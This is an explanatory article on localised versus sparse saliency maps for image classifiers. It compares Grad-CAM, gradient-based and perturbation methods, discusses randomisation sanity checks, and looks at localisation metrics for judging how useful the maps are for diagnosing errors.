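# Localised or sparse saliency maps for diagnosing image-classifier errors

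## What are localised and sparse explanations, and what is an error diagnosis?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "husky" or "wolf". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose parameters a training procedure adjusts on labelled pictures until the outputs largely match the labels. For each picture the network computes one number per class, the class score, and a function named softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. With scores $z_1,\dots,z_C$ for $C$ classes, the probability of class $c$ is

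$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the only two classes are "wolf", with a score of 3, and "husky", with a score of 1, the confidence in "wolf" is about 0.88. A wrong prediction can have as high a confidence as a right one, and the confidence does not show which part of the picture influenced the prediction.

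A saliency map is an array the size of the image that scores each pixel or region for its importance to one chosen output. The same photograph therefore has one map for "wolf" and another for "husky". Software usually lays the map over the photograph in colour, which is why it is also called a heatmap. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that users also bring different questions to a map: "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" or "Why dog?". The paper uses "coarse-grained" for the broad class in the last question. When "coarse" describes a map, it refers instead to how finely the map divides the picture.

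*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) contains the standard example of a classifier that is wrong for a visible reason. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, and it then output "wolf" for a husky on snow. Two maps of that photograph, both made for the output "wolf", could look very different. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late network layer by their gradients, might show a single soft patch over the snow in the lower half of the frame, spilling onto the dog's legs. A gradient map, which records how strongly the class score responds to a small change in each pixel, might show thousands of bright specks, most of them in the grain of the snow and others along the dog's outline and around its eyes. Both maps could be accurate accounts of the same computation. A viewer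 would probably say "snow" at once from the Grad-CAM map, but with the gradient map would have to decide whether the specks on the outline belong to the dog or to the snow behind it.

The same contrast appears in newer networks. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compares two ways of turning a network's attention weights into a map. The version that also uses gradients had more high-frequency artefacts, especially in the background, while the version without gradients was smoother and more coherent.

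### Four properties of a map

"Coarse against fine" and "localised against sparse" are convenient labels for these two maps, but they run together four properties that can vary separately.

Spatial resolution is the size of the smallest area that a method can score separately. Grad-CAM has the resolution of the last convolutional layer, which in ResNet50, a common network, is a 7 by 7 grid. On a 224 by 224 pixel input, each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, and any smoothness in the finished map comes from interpolation between cells. A gradient map has a resolution of one pixel. Resolution sets only the minimum size of the region a map can mark, so a method that scores every pixel may still mark half the image.

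Sparsity is the degree to which a map's total weight sits on few pixels. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measure it with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. In its usual form, with the sizes of the $N$ pixel scores sorted from smallest to largest as $v_{(1)},\dots,v_{(N)}$, the index is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\sum_j v_{(j)}}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac12}{N}.$$

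The index is 0 when every pixel has the same score and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all the weight. A map that spreads its weight evenly over a fraction $p$ of the image and leaves the rest blank has an index of $1-p$, wherever those pixels lie.

Connectedness describes whether the marked pixels touch and form one or a few regions. Coverage is the share of the object that the map marks. A few invented maps of a husky photograph show how freely these properties combine. Suppose the image is 224 by 224 pixels, the dog fills 40 per cent of it and the snow 50 per cent, and each map gives equal weight to every pixel it marks.

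| What the map marks | Gini index | Separate regions | Share of the dog marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole dog | 0.60 | 1 | 100% |
| All the snow | 0.50 | 1 | 0% |
| A patch of 20 by 20 pixels around one eye | 0.99 | 1 | 2% |
| 400 single pixels strewn over the dog | 0.99 | 400 | 2% |

The patch around the eye is as sparse as the strewn pixels and as connected as the map of the whole dog, so a map can be both sparse and localised. The two kinds of map are tendencies of particular methods rather than strict opposites. The map of the snow covers none of the dog, but it is the correct map for this classifier. Covering the object is useful only when the classifier relies on the object, and a person diagnosing an error cannot assume that it does.

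Fine resolution does not guarantee sparsity either. Bhusal and colleagues computed gradient maps for an ordinarily trained network on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and found an average Gini index of 0.51. A map that highlighted half of the picture evenly and left the rest blank would have about the same index. They describe such maps as noisy and diffuse. When they trained networks on images altered to provoke errors (adversarial training), the maps became sparser, with the index rising from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. Adding a smoothing step inside the network kept nearly all of that sparsity and made the maps visually more coherent. They used the same formula for every map, so the classifier may contribute as much to a map's speckle as the method does.

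### Three diagnostic tasks

Error diagnosis can mean noticing that one prediction is wrong, finding the cue behind a prediction already known to be wrong, or finding a shortcut that the whole model uses. A cue is an image feature that the classifier actually relies on. A shortcut is a cue that goes with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, such as snow in images labelled "wolf". Ribeiro and colleagues similarly distinguished trusting a single prediction from trusting a model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) hypothesised that the explanation people need depends on whether they want to understand one decision or a general pattern, how much time they have and how expert they are. All three factors are relevant to the choice of map.

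Someone checking a new prediction for errors does not have the true label. A doctor looking at an X-ray with the classifier's output beside it may have seconds to decide whether to doubt that output. A localised map suits a quick decision, and weight that falls plainly outside the object is a reason for suspicion. But many errors look normal on such a map. If a classifier labels a kit fox a red fox, a broad patch over the animal's head is also what one would expect for a right answer. A finer map might show a difference, but only to someone who knows which details separate the two species. Location may also be a weak warning sign. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, scored maps by how densely their weight fell within the relevant part of the chest and added that score to an error detector based on confidence.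 This never raised the detector's area under the curve by more than 0.011, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1.

Finding the cue is a different task, because the person already knows that the answer is wrong and can take longer. Here the size of the cue matters most. Snow fills a large part of a photograph, and a coarse map shows it well. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) studied a classifier of leaves as well as one of huskies and wolves, and the leaf classifier seemed to rely on the veins or the margin of the leaf. A Grad-CAM cell 32 pixels wide covers a vein and the tissue on both sides of it. A gradient map has the opposite problem with large cues. It tends to break one large important area into many small ones, and the reader cannot tell whether the cue is the whole area or some combination of the pieces. Colin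 and colleagues therefore suggest that different methods suit cues of different sizes, but they offer this as a hypothesis to explain their results and did not test it separately.

Some cues have no specific location for either kind of map to mark. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia-toned picture "retro". Because the tone covers the whole image, the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label.

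To find a shortcut that the model uses in general, a person has to compare maps across many images, including images that the classifier gets right, because a feature that matters in one prediction may not matter in others. A wolf on snow labelled "wolf" is a correct prediction made for the wrong reason, and it is evidence of the fault just as the mislabelled husky is. A shortcut shows up as the same feature marked in many images, which is easier to notice when each map is quick to read and the marked feature has a name. That favours localised maps as long as the shortcut is large. A photographer's stamp 10 pixels square would fill about a tenth of a single Grad-CAM cell, and the patch over that corner of the image would suggest that the classifier was using the background.

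### The case for regions and the case for detail

The argument for broad regions starts from how much a person can take in. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight can be inspected. Their own method therefore scores superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and shows only a handful of them. *PCEvE* (2024), which explains classifiers of human figure drawings by body part, adds that pixel-level maps leave a human to work out what a marked region means. This takes effort, and because the interpretation is loose, it invites confirmation bias. For example, someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on the ears can find marked pixels there if enough are scattered across the image. Broad maps are also open to this bias, since a patch over a dog's head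 is just as easy to read as proof that the classifier has learned what dogs look like.

Defenders of fine maps reply that knowing which object the classifier used is often not enough. *Grad-CAM* (2016) gives the example of a tiger cat, a variety distinguished by its stripes. A patch over the cat does not show that the stripes matter. The paper treats high resolution and class discrimination (marking the evidence for one class and not for another in the same picture) as separate qualities, and credits its coarse maps only with class discrimination. Elisha and colleagues name the fur pattern and blue eyes as the distinguishing details of a husky. They add that fur texture helps explain why a dog is a husky and not a shih-tzu, but is irrelevant to why it is a dog and not a cat. The need for detail therefore grows as the confused classes become more similar.

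Fine maps are often criticised for looking like noise. Smoothed, adversarially trained networks can produce cleaner ones, and when Bhusal and colleagues showed maps to 65 people, the participants rated those from such networks as more sufficient and more trustworthy. These ratings do not establish that the maps help people diagnose errors, because a person can trust a map and still misread the error. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent. Moreover, retraining a classifier to get a legible map produces a different classifier, which may make different mistakes.

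Both arguments can be put in terms of "cognitive chunks", which Doshi-Velez and Kim define as the basic units of an explanation. They ask what form an explanation's chunks take, how many there are and how they fit together. For example, "chair" can be a single chunk standing for a collection of pixels. *SWAG*, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, applies the idea to saliency maps. They argue that class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, have large chunks because the underlying grid is only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14, and that chunks of that size can make an explanation inaccurate or even misleading. In a gradient map each chunk is one pixel, which they consider too low-level to explain a decision comprehensibly. A 224 by 224 image therefore has 49 or 196 chunks in a class activation map and 50,176 in a gradient map. Their method averages gradients within superpixels, starting from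 about 300 per image. They found that the number is a compromise, because large superpixels run over the edge of the object and small ones make the map harder to interpret.

There is some evidence that chunks matter to people. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran controlled experiments in which people used explanations to predict or check a system's responses. The number of chunks affected people's performance more than the repetition of variables did. Those chunks were newly defined concepts, not image patches, so the result supports the argument only generally.

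The counting in *SWAG* is also open to question, because it treats the units a method computes with as the units a person sees. A person looking at a Grad-CAM map sees a patch on the snow, which is one chunk, rather than 49 cells. A gradient map whose bright pixels line up along a cat's stripes may also amount to one chunk, "stripes", while the same number of pixels scattered over a snowfield may form none. The count also depends on expertise, as Doshi-Velez and Kim observe of chunks in general. A botanist may see "vein" where a layperson sees some thin lines. On this reading, a fine map is hard to use when its weight doesn't form anything the person can recognise, and pixel-level resolution is not a problem in itself.

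Even when a saliency map marks a region that can be named, such as a dog's ear, it may not identify the cue the classifier used. Colin and colleagues note that saliency maps show where to look in an image, but not what in that place drives the decision. The classifier may be responding to the ear's pointed tip or to its narrow base, and a sharper outline of the ear would not show which.

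## Why do some methods mark whole regions and others scattered pixels?

The resolution of a saliency map depends on the unit the method scores, which may be a grid cell, a pixel, a patch or a shape. Many methods also join neighbouring units. Both maps of the husky photograph come from the same classifier, so these choices explain much of the difference between the soft patch in one and the bright specks in the other.

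### Grad-CAM and the late layers

A convolutional network processes a picture in layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map. Most networks shrink these grids from layer to layer, so late feature maps have few cells, but the filters that produce them respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects. *Grad-CAM* uses the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between detecting such patterns and keeping spatial detail.

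Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the response of feature map $k$ at cell $(u,v)$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and let $z_c$ be the score of class $c$. Grad-CAM first computes one weight per feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}.$$

The derivative describes how fast the class score would rise with the response at one cell, and the weight is its average over the grid. The method then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

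$$L_c(u,v)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(u,v)\Big).$$

Finally, bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by giving each pixel a distance-weighted average of the nearest cells.

A leaf vein 4 pixels wide that runs straight across a 32-pixel cell in ResNet50's 7 by 7 grid covers one eighth of the cell. The vein may be the only reason for the cell's high value, but the whole cell gets that value, and interpolation spreads it further. The map would look the same if the classifier had used the tissue beside the vein. VGG, an older network, has a finer 14 by 14 grid in its last convolutional layer, with cells 16 pixels wide. A vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them together, has the same grid if its patches are 16 pixels wide. In these grids, the vein still covers only a quarter of a cell.

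Earlier layers have finer grids, but *Grad-CAM* reports that maps from these layers are much worse at separating one class from another. A finer grid in the late layers seems to help locate objects. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed some late layers from GoogLeNet, which raised its grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. They counted an image as an error unless one of five guesses had both the right class and a well-placed box. The error rate fell from 49.3 to 43.0 per cent, although the altered network was slightly worse at naming the class. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to resolution, but they had also added a new layer and retrained the network.

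Grad-CAM's ReLU step can also hide evidence that is useful for diagnosis. The husky's face may lower the score for "wolf", but ReLU sets such negative cells to zero, so they look the same as an empty patch of sky. *Grad-CAM* justifies the step by noting that maps without it sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and localised objects less well. Someone who wants to know why the classifier rejected "husky" might prefer to keep the negative cells.

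### Why a class activation map is not a second opinion

Grad-CAM generalises the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues, which works for networks with a particular ending. In these networks, ResNet50 among them, global average pooling replaces each feature map by its average. A linear head then multiplies the averages by learned weights $w_{kc}$ and adds a constant $b_c$, the bias:

$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v).$$

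Both sums are finite, so their order can be swapped:

$$z_c-b_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v),\qquad M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v).$$

Here $M_c$ is the class activation map, and its average over the grid equals the class score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues write this identity with sums instead of averages and set the bias to zero. Chapagai and colleagues include the bias in their radiograph study. In such a network, the derivative of $z_c$ with respect to $A_k(u,v)$ is $w_{kc}/HW$ at every cell. Grad-CAM is therefore the class activation map with its negative cells set to zero and the rest divided by a constant.

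If the bias is zero and a 2 by 2 map for "wolf" has the values 9, 1, −1 and −1, the class score is the map's average, 2. A map with 2 in every cell gives the same score. The score therefore determines the map's average but not its layout, which is the only information the map adds. After ReLU, the first map becomes 9, 1, 0 and 0, and its average, 2.5, no longer equals the class score.

This limits what a person looking for errors can learn from a strong patch. If the classifier confidently labels a husky "wolf", the score for "wolf" is high, so the map must have high values somewhere. A viewer who takes those values as confirmation of the prediction counts the same evidence twice. Software also commonly rescales each map to its own maximum, so a weak score can produce as bright a patch as a strong one. The patch's location can still be informative, as Chapagai and colleagues point out.

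### Gradients that change from one pixel to the next

A gradient map goes back past the feature maps to the pixels. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$G_i(x)=\frac{\partial z_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

where $x$ is the image and $x_i$ is the value of one pixel. The derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and the effect of a larger change may be quite different. An invented classifier shows how this can break a large cue into specks. Suppose its score for "wolf" is the sum, over all pixels of snow, of

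$$h(x_i)=x_i+0.002\,\sin(1000\,x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of the pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term never adds or subtracts more than 0.002, so for practical purposes the score depends on the total brightness of the snow and every pixel counts alike. But the slope is

$$h'(x_i)=1+2\cos(1000\,x_i),$$

which swings between −1 and 3. A change in brightness of about 0.003, less than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary photograph, can take it from one extreme to the other. Real snow varies by several such steps, so pixels with a slope of 3 would lie next to pixels with a slope of 0 or −1. The map would show specks even though the cue is the whole snowfield.

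Real networks have a similar source of instability. Most consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for the rest, and the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually added a fixed pattern of noise to an image, too faint for a person to notice. The classifier labelled the image correctly at every step, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed greatly, even compared with the largest derivative in the whole image.

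Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) show theoretically in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that in a plain network of ReLU units, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers between the unit in question and the output. With ten layers, the correlation is below 0.001. Networks such as ResNet50 have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. In these networks the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. The analysis covers networks with random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. It also compares the gradients at two inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one input. The result makes it plausible that the gradient at a single image is unrepresentative, but it does not prove that this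 causes the speckle in a trained network's map.

Smilkov and colleagues themselves call the instability account a conjecture. They allow that the maps may be faithful and that pixels scattered across the image may be central to the decision. This matters for diagnosis because smoothing brings out the true cue if the specks come from instability but hides it if the classifier does depend on scattered pixels.

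### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

A plain gradient can also miss a cue entirely. Once a photograph contains plenty of snow, a little more or less may barely change the score for "wolf", so the gradient over the snow is close to zero although the snow decided the answer. This is saturation. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deal with it by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, to the actual image:

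$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt,$$

where $F$ is the classifier's output for the chosen class. The pixel scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. Like a class activation map, then, the method distributes over the image a quantity that the classifier already supplies, but it distributes it over pixels instead of grid cells.

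The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ affects how the map looks. Smilkov and colleagues note that multiplying by the image gives sharper maps, but that a sharp edge in the photograph can then produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map cannot highlight a black ball on a white background even if the classifier correctly recognises it.

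SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, addresses the instability directly. It adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting gradient maps:

$$\hat G(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}G(x+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

In the invented snow example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves each pixel's value across many swings of the slope, and these largely cancel in the average. A single slope typically differs from the true average of 1 by about 1.4. Averaging over 50 noisy copies reduces the typical difference to about 0.2, so the snow appears as a nearly even region.

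The average runs over copies of the image, not neighbouring pixels, so the resolution remains one pixel and a thin vein can in principle remain visible. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients. They judged by eye because there was no known correct map to compare with.

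Smoothing has drawbacks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the smoothed map as slightly less precise about the exact image, since it averages over a neighbourhood of images. Noise of 10 or 20 per cent may also hide a faint texture, and a classifier that relies on that texture could respond differently to the noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues raise the possibility that the method's maps look sharper because noise affects some textures more than others. Some noisy copies also contain values outside the valid range for pixels, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to an estimated 12.6 per cent of the remaining speckle to these values.

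### Patches, superpixels and shapes

Other methods hide part of the image and record how the output changes. In the simplest version, occlusion, a patch $P$ receives the score

$$E(P)=z_c(x)-z_c(x_{\setminus P}),$$

where $x_{\setminus P}$ is the image with the patch covered. The width of the patch is a choice of the user. If a patch 32 pixels wide covers a vein, the whole patch receives the credit. A patch 4 pixels wide can isolate part of the vein, but hiding so little may leave the score unchanged because the rest of the vein is still visible. A related method, RISE, covers the image with many random patterns and weights each pattern by the output that it leaves.

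LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, works with superpixels. It hides random combinations of them and fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs:

$$f_c(s)\approx w_0+\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Every pixel in a superpixel then takes the same score, $w_j$. If software divides a 224 by 224 image into 50 superpixels, each has about 1,000 pixels on average, almost exactly the area of one ResNet50 cell. With the roughly 300 superpixels that Hartley and colleagues used, the average is about 167 pixels, or a square 13 pixels wide. Superpixels follow visible edges, so the map looks more exact than a Grad-CAM patch of the same size. Those outlines come from the photograph, however, and are not evidence that the classifier uses the outline of anything.

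XRAI turns the scattered pixels of an integrated-gradients map into regions without changing the classifier or its gradients. It divides the image into overlapping segments of several sizes, adds up the pixel scores within each, and builds the map from the segments with the highest totals relative to their area.

Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, argue that the choice of unit should be a central decision in designing a method, because different units give different explanations. Their units are shapes extracted using brightness thresholds. For each threshold, the algorithm finds the connected areas that are darker than the threshold and those that are at least as bright, then fills any holes in them. Any two of these shapes are either separate or nested, so together they form a tree. The algorithm discards any shape that overlaps an already selected one by more than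 half, and labels each remaining shape by size and geometry, for example "small circle".

Each shape then receives a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides a joint result among the players who produced it. If $v(S)$ is the class score when only the shapes in the set $S$ are visible and grey replaces the others, the value of shape $i$ among $M$ shapes is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

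A shape's value is the average effect of adding it, over all orders in which the shapes could appear. For example, suppose "wolf" scores 0 with nothing visible, 3 with only the snow, 1 with only the dog and 3 with both. The snow adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 2.5. The dog adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. With many shapes an exact calculation would take too long, so Prabhakaran and colleagues estimate the values from 1,024 combinations. A pixel's score in the final map is the sum of the values of all shapes that contain it.

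The method cannot detect the influence of pixels outside the selected shapes, because those pixels stay visible in every test. It also fills holes in shapes, so if snow surrounds a dog, the snow's shape includes the dog. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture, which would probably include the grain of snow.

### Masks whose size is part of the objective

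Mask optimisation does not fix a list of units in advance. It searches for a mask $m$ that keeps a small part of the image and still gives a high score. Meaningful perturbation, an early method by Fong and Vedaldi, solves a problem of the form

$$\max_m\ z_c(m\otimes x)-\lambda\sum_i m_i-\beta\,R(m),$$

where $m\otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. The second term charges a price $\lambda$ for every pixel kept, so a higher $\lambda$ gives a smaller mask. The third term penalises irregular shapes. Suppose that $R$ counts the borders between kept and blurred pixels. A block of 20 by 20 pixels has 80 such borders, while 400 isolated pixels have 1,600. The isolated pixels can win only if they raise the class score by more than $1{,}520\,\beta$ above what the block achieves. A large enough $\beta$ therefore produces a connected region whatever the classifier uses.

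Without these penalties, the search usually finds masks that exploit the network's weaknesses, as adversarial images do, and reveal little about its normal behaviour. The penalties suppress these artefacts, but they also suppress real fine cues. I-GOS, which guides the search with integrated gradients, keeps the same two kinds of penalty.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so that nobody can say what a given pair of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ means. Their method fixes the area instead:

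$$m_a=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal M,\ \sum_i m_i=aN} z_c(m\otimes x),$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels, $a$ is the share to keep and $\mathcal M$ is a set of smooth masks. The algorithm repeats the search for several areas and selects the smallest mask that reaches a required score, by default the score of the whole image. In one of their examples, keeping about 15 per cent of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it.

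The choice of areas also limits the detail. The smallest area in these experiments was 5 per cent of the image, or about 2,500 pixels at 224 by 224. A vein 4 pixels wide that crosses the image covers 896 pixels. Even a mask centred on the vein would have to include a good deal of leaf, and the smoothness requirement would prevent it from following the vein closely.

The following figures are for a 224 by 224 image.

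| Method | Smallest area it can mark | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on ResNet50 | 1,024 pixels | 7 by 7 grid |
| Grad-CAM on VGG | 256 pixels | 14 by 14 grid |
| Gradient map, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | 1 pixel | the image itself |
| LIME with 50 superpixels | about 1,000 pixels on average | number of superpixels |
| Extremal perturbation, smallest mask tested | about 2,500 pixels | chosen area |

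### Maps of scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output back to the input. They compared the map with the original as they went. A fully randomised network has no learned cues, so a map that is still the same at that point cannot be evidence that the trained classifier learned one.

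Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Two methods known for crisp pictures, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, showed no change however much of the network was random. Guided Backprop alters the gradient calculation by discarding negative signals on the way back through each ReLU unit:

$$R^{l}=\mathbf 1[R^{l+1}>0]\;\mathbf 1[f^{l}>0]\;R^{l+1},$$

where $f^l$ is the activity of the unit and $R$ is the signal passing back. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work in which Guided Backprop seems to partly reconstruct the input image, which would explain both the clean lines and the indifference to the weights. Such a map of the husky could look excellent and contain almost nothing about the error.

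In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled the network in several stages. But when they ranked the pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. The method multiplies by the image, which keeps the image's structure visible even as the signs become random. A viewer who sees only brightness, not signs, could mistake the scrambled network's map for one from the trained network.

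Adebayo and colleagues also explain why outlines appear so readily in saliency maps. In a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLU units are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there. The pattern changes at an edge, and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random. This may explain some of the specks along the dog's outline. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no classifier, produced images that closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

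A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks had memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

The results for Grad-CAM are not entirely consistent. On one similarity measure, which compares local structure, its maps for scrambled networks were as close to its original maps as Guided Backprop's were to its own. Smooth maps may score highly on this measure simply because they contain little fine structure. More recently, Chapagai and colleagues scrambled only the final layer of their two chest X-ray classifiers. The average rank correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer.

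Later work partly supports and partly qualifies the original verdict. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to scrambled weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, even a random network may produce a map of that object, because nothing else in the picture has much structure. So the paper used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop passed this version of the test by marking the object that determined the label, so Guided Backprop's maps do depend on the classifier in some settings. But a picture of a husky in a snowfield is closer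 to the single-object case, where a crisp outline is weak evidence of what the classifier used.

### The classifier's share

Changing the classifier also changes the maps, even when the method stays the same. Zhou and colleagues trained one network with global average pooling and another with max pooling, which keeps only the highest response in each feature map. They reasoned that average pooling encourages the network to respond to every distinctive part of an object, while max pooling encourages it to find just one. The two networks classified about equally well, with errors of 13.2 and 13.9 per cent when allowed five guesses, but the error in locating objects was 43.0 per cent with average pooling and 45.3 per cent with max pooling. The effect is small, but it suggests that part of the breadth of a class activation map comes from how the network was built and trained.

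The effect on gradient maps appears larger. Smilkov and colleagues found that training a network on noisy images made its gradient maps cleaner, and that SmoothGrad then cleaned them further. Bhusal and colleagues' results also support this, since adversarial training made their maps sparser without any change to the formula for the map.

These results do not show what percentage of a map's appearance comes from the method and what percentage from the classifier, but the two contributions are fairly distinct. The method sets the smallest area that a map can mark and largely determines whether the marks join up. Within those limits, for methods that pass the randomisation checks, the classifier determines where the map is strongest. In gradient maps, it also influences how speckled the map is. The size of the marks is therefore poor evidence of the size of the cue. A classifier that uses a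 single vein of a leaf could produce a broad Grad-CAM patch, and one that uses a whole snowfield could produce a gradient map full of specks.

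## How can the usefulness of an explanation for diagnosis be measured?

For an ordinary classifier, nobody knows what the correct saliency map looks like. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this a paradox, because judging an explanation takes precise knowledge of the model's behaviour, which people lack when they want an explanation. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as comparing the map with an outline a person drew around the object, measuring how simple the map is, or testing what people can do with it. Deletion and insertion scores test whether the classifier's output depends on the pixels the map ranks as important, by hiding or restoring pixels in that order.

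A small invented example shows how far the substitutes can disagree. An image has 4 by 4 cells, and the object fills the central four. The classifier ignores the object and relies on the top left cell, which is background. Two methods produce these maps of the same prediction:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.05&0&0\\0&0.2&0.2&0.05\\0.05&0.2&0.2&0\\0&0&0.05&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0.4&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

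Map A is localised on the object, with a slight spill into four neighbouring cells. Map B gives 0.6 to the cell that the classifier relies on and 0.4 to one object cell. B is partly wrong, because the classifier does not use the object at all, but only B would help someone find the fault.

### Agreement with a human outline

The pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), uses only the highest-scoring pixel of a map. The map scores a hit if that pixel lies on an object of the chosen class, and a miss otherwise. A method's accuracy is the fraction of its maps that score a hit. Map A scores a hit, but Map B scores a miss because its highest-scoring cell is in the background.

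Intersection over union compares areas. The evaluator chooses a threshold and treats every pixel above it as marked. If $M$ is the set of marked pixels and $O$ is the set inside the human outline or box, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap O|}{|M\cup O|}.$$

With a threshold of 0.1, map A marks exactly the four object cells and scores 1.0. Map B marks two cells, one of them on the object. B's marked cells and the object cells have one cell in common and together cover five, so B scores 0.2.

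Weakly supervised localisation puts a box around the marked pixels and counts a success if its overlap with the human box exceeds 0.5. It is called weakly supervised because the classifier was trained on class labels but no boxes. Map B fails this test more narrowly. The tightest box around its two cells covers nine cells, including the whole object, so the overlap is 4/9, or 0.44. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a version that keeps everything above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and boxes only the largest connected group. Map B's cells do not touch, so its box would shrink to a single cell and the overlap would fall to 0.25 at most.

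Intersection over union favours localised maps because it penalises every part of the object that a map leaves blank. The 20 by 20 pixel patch around the husky's eye would score 0.02 even if the eye were exactly what the classifier used. *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* (2020) left gradient backpropagation out of its localisation test on the grounds that it highlights only the edges of the object.

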